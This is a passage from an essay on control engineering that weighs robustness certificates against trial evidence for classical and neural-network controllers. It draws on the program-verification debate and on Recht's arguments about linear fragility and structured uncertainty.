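Those new trials would also show that her guess of 30% was too high. Proofs and trials can therefore support each other, since trials can bound the failure rate of plants outside the set, which the proof leaves open. Ord and colleagues argue more generally that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is wrong. If the certificate has a 2% chance of being unsound and the trials independently have a 5% chance of being misleading, the chance that both are wrong is one in a thousand. But trials in a simulator that uses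 the same model as the certificate are not independent of it, because an omitted load would be missing from both.

Two risks of 0.6% can also affect a fleet differently. If 100 trolleys each fail independently with a probability of 0.6%, there is a 45% chance that at least one fails. If the designer's doubt is about something that all her trolleys share, the chance of any failure is at most 2%, but about 30 trolleys fail if any do. The expected number of failures is the same. An operator who can replace one broken trolley but not thirty might prefer the independent risk, while an aircraft maker might prefer the shared risk because it makes it less likely that anything fails.

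### The argument for a difference of kind

The opposing argument is that a certificate provides four things that a record of successful trials doesn't: a proof that covers every member of a continuous set, written premises that can be challenged one at a time, an indication of how close the limit is, and a way for engineers to trace a failure to a false premise.

The clearest advantage of a proof is that it can cover a continuous set. There are infinitely many delays between zero and 1.2 seconds, and 500 trials test at most 500 of them. A proof also needs less information about how often each case occurs. Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* (2024), give the example of a guarantee that a drone will not crash as long as peak gusts stay below 35 mph. Such a guarantee may be more practical than estimating the probability of every gust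 strength, although Tedrake warns that worst-case certificates are often pessimistic.

More trials alone will never close this gap, but trials combined with a limit on how fast the results can change between them can. For this trolley, each point of the Nyquist curve moves by at most 0.5 per second of added delay. If the designer calculates the curve for delays of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 seconds, the closest it comes to $-1$ is about 0.18, at 1.2 seconds. Every delay in between is within 0.2 seconds of one she has checked, so its curve differs from the checked one by at most 0.1 and cannot reach $-1$. The four calculations therefore prove stability for every delay from 0 to 1.2 seconds.

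The same reasoning works for a neural network if we can bound how steeply its output changes with its input, as some methods for verifying neural controllers do. Without such a bound, it doesn't work for a classical controller either. A hand-tuned PID controller and a neural policy that have each passed 500 trials have the same sort of evidence behind them.

Written premises are valuable because a sceptic knows what to check. She can time the camera, weigh the trolley and look for anything hanging from it. A simulator also has written premises, in its code and parameter ranges, but there may be thousands of them, and no theorem identifies which ones the policy depends on. A verified network has a short list like the trolley's, which might include the premise that the motor delivers within 25% of the commanded torque. Either list can be incomplete. The adaptive controllers that Rohrs and colleagues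 criticised had a stated assumption about the plant's order that a reader could have found, but a reader of the X-43A's separation analysis would not have found the pitching-moment error, because nobody had written it down.

A margin also measures how far the modelled loop is from instability. A count of clean trials doesn't measure this distance, although engineers can record how close each run came to a limit. When a loop fails the small-gain test, the proof also constructs a particular error that would destabilise the loop. Engineers can then study this error in nonlinear simulations, as the lecture notes for NASA's workshop *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025) point out.

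Verifying a neural network controller usually gives only a lower bound on the error it can tolerate. One pendulum controller certified for errors of up to 0.0015 passed every random test at 0.05, so its real limit is still largely unknown. For a simple linear loop, the gain margin is exact for the model. This is an advantage for classical control, but better verifiers would reduce it.

A property that is difficult to prove may also be fragile. Ames and Doyle formalise this idea for the stability of linear systems in *Complexity and Fragility in Stability for Linear Systems*. Inferring fragility from a long neural network verification would be risky, because the length may come from loose bounds. For example, two methods certified very different regions for the same pendulum controller, although the controller was equally fragile whichever method was used.

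Finally, a certificate makes a failure more informative. If the theorem is correct and a trolley goes unstable, at least one premise must be false. A single failure is enough to show this, whereas it would not rule out a failure rate of 0.6%. It doesn't show which premise is false, though. The X-43A's investigators could not trace the loss to any single error. A failure of a verified network would be just as informative. Even when a network is unverified, an engineer can often approximate it by a linear controller near the point where the trouble began and compute an ordinary loop gain there.

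The difference of kind is between controllers that people have analysed and controllers that they have only tried out. Most neural policies are in the second group, and so are many classical controllers. Classical controllers are easier to analyse, and this advantage is very large for a plant with a hundred states. It is still a difference of degree, because it depends on the effort required and the tools available, though it may decide which controller an engineer can responsibly use today.

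### The dispute over program proofs

Someone might still object that people can read the trolley's proof but not the verified pendulum's. Computer scientists had the same argument decades ago about program verification, which tries to prove that software meets its specification. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. According to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct.

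De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, rework it and use the result. They describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists whose results contradicted each other. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither proof could be discredited until a third group's work supported the Americans. A 20,000-line verification of a program never goes through this process, because nobody will read it. A programmer whose software passed verification would know that it was formally correct, but not "to what extent it is reliable, dependable, trustworthy, safe". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also feared that designers would remove safeguards from systems they believed to be proven, which would make any failure worse.

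This objection has some merit for controllers. Many people have checked and used Nyquist's criterion, and nobody has read the pendulum's verification line by line. People can instead scrutinise the verifier, a program they can test on many problems. Engineers using classical methods rely on software in the same way when they compute bounds on the structured singular value. The scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues describe also protects the theorem much better than the uncertainty set. Thousands of engineers have used the standard stability tests, but only a small team may ever examine the aerodynamic model of a particular rocket.

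De Millo and colleagues claimed to have found "differences in kind" between short algorithms and the large programs that businesses run. An algorithm has a brief specification that may stay the same for centuries, while a billing system has a huge one that changes all the time. This distinction applies to controllers too, but it separates simple tasks from complicated ones. It is much harder to specify what a household robot should do than to specify what it means for a trolley to stop at its mark, and a classical controller would not make the robot's task any easier to specify.

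The philosopher Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs as causes of what a physical computer does. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory. Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989) replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that verification researchers had never promised one. Fetzer answered in the same pages that physical systems allow only relative verification, which lacks the conclusiveness of absolute verification. This is essentially the distinction between a theorem about a set of plants and a belief about one machine.

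Another reply, from Ladkin (2019) in *Fetzer*, is that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If every program satisfies the specification, the proof takes one step, so verification cannot be impossible. This is a fair answer to Fetzer's more sweeping claim, but such a proof is worthless to a user. A robustness certificate is nearly as worthless if its uncertainty set contains only the nominal model.

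For control engineers, the most useful contribution is the logician Jon Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which describes a "Fallacy of Identification", the mistake of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it represents. A theorem about a model corresponds to a fact about the world if the model fits closely enough, but this fit usually can't be proved mathematically. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and Barwise sees no more reason to distrust proofs about computers than other applied proofs, provided the evidence for the models is equally good. He thinks models of computers are better than average, since people build computers and know how they work.

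In a control loop, this favours the neural network more than its critics might expect. The network is a program whose parameters its designer knows exactly, so a theorem that treats it as a mathematical function makes only a small assumption, mainly about rounding and timing. People know least about the plant, which is the same whichever controller they choose.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who had answered De Millo and colleagues in 1979, later complained in *Letter to the Editor* that they had compared sensible engineering with the most naive version of verification. Comparing a carefully certified classical controller with an unanalysed network is a similar mistake, and so is comparing a well-tested network with a textbook regulator.

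### What linear fragility teaches about nonlinear systems

Benjamin Recht, who helped develop coarse-ID control, complains in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026) that computer scientists build things and patch them when they break, while control theorists want more mathematics before anyone builds anything. This and his other posts on the graduate course he taught in spring 2026 are informal opinions, not research results. He takes Doyle's counterexample to show that the regulator's margins are "a bit of a mathematical illusion", since they disappear once the controller has to estimate what it cannot measure. He thinks real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

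*Structured Uncertainties* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. Recht considers a plant with several inputs and outputs whose steady behaviour under feedback is described by a matrix $T$. One matrix with the properties he gives is

$$T = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 250 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

If the only error is a change of gain in the channels, the loop tolerates errors of up to 200% when both gains change together and, for this matrix, also when they change separately. But if the error can also carry a signal from one channel to the other, the loop tolerates only 0.4%. The matrix has a path with a gain of 250 from the second channel to the first and no path back, so a stray connection that returns 0.4% of the signal, with the right sign, completes a loop with a gain of one.

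The tolerated error therefore differs by a factor of 500 depending on which errors the designer thinks are possible, even though the controller and the nominal plant are the same. Experts don't agree that a designer should always restrict the errors to those with the same structure as the system. Trefethen (2007), in *Why structured eigenvalue perturbation analysis may be inappropriate for analyzing robustness*, calls this seemingly obvious conclusion unjustified.

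Recht argues that if a robustness problem appears in simple linear examples, nobody should assume that hard nonlinear ones are free of it. This argument is sound against general claims. Linear plants are a special case of nonlinear ones, so a training method said to give robust controllers for all plants must also succeed on Doyle's plant, and a single failure there refutes the claim.

The lesson is less reliable for predicting how a particular robot will behave. Its plant may be nothing like Doyle's, and nonlinear effects sometimes help, as when friction stops a small oscillation from growing. In *Reticulating Splines* (2026), Recht himself describes a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car did just as well as a more accurate one. Linear fragility is a good reason to test a nonlinear controller for the same weakness, but it is not evidence that the controller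 has it.

In the same post, Recht argues that classical optimal control depends on simulation as much as reinforcement learning does. A designer can find the linear-quadratic regulator by repeatedly simulating the model and adjusting the commands, and the result is only as good as the model. Recht writes that the model has to be perfect "in exactly the right places", which designers usually can't identify in advance.

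Measurements may not help, because engineers usually run expensive robots with their basic controllers switched on. If the plant is $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ and the controller is $u_t = Kx_t$, the recorded data determine only the sum $A + BK$. With $K = -0.7$, this sum is 0.5 both for a plant with $A = 1.2$ and $B = 1$ and for one with $A = 0.85$ and $B = 0.5$, so no amount of data from this loop can distinguish them. If the designer then changes $K$ to $-2.3$, the sum becomes $-1.1$ for the first plant, which goes unstable, and $-0.3$ for the second, which settles faster than before. The same problem arises whether the designer uses the data to build an uncertainty set or a simulator.

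Training a policy on randomly varied simulators also requires choosing which distribution to use. Recht asks what it would even mean to sample the friction of a surface. A worst-case designer avoids that question because she needs only a range of values.

His emphasis on expertise is harder to accept in full. Pilot programmes do reveal effects that nobody thought to model, but experience with the Delta II also led the Delta III's designers to leave out the 4 Hz mode.
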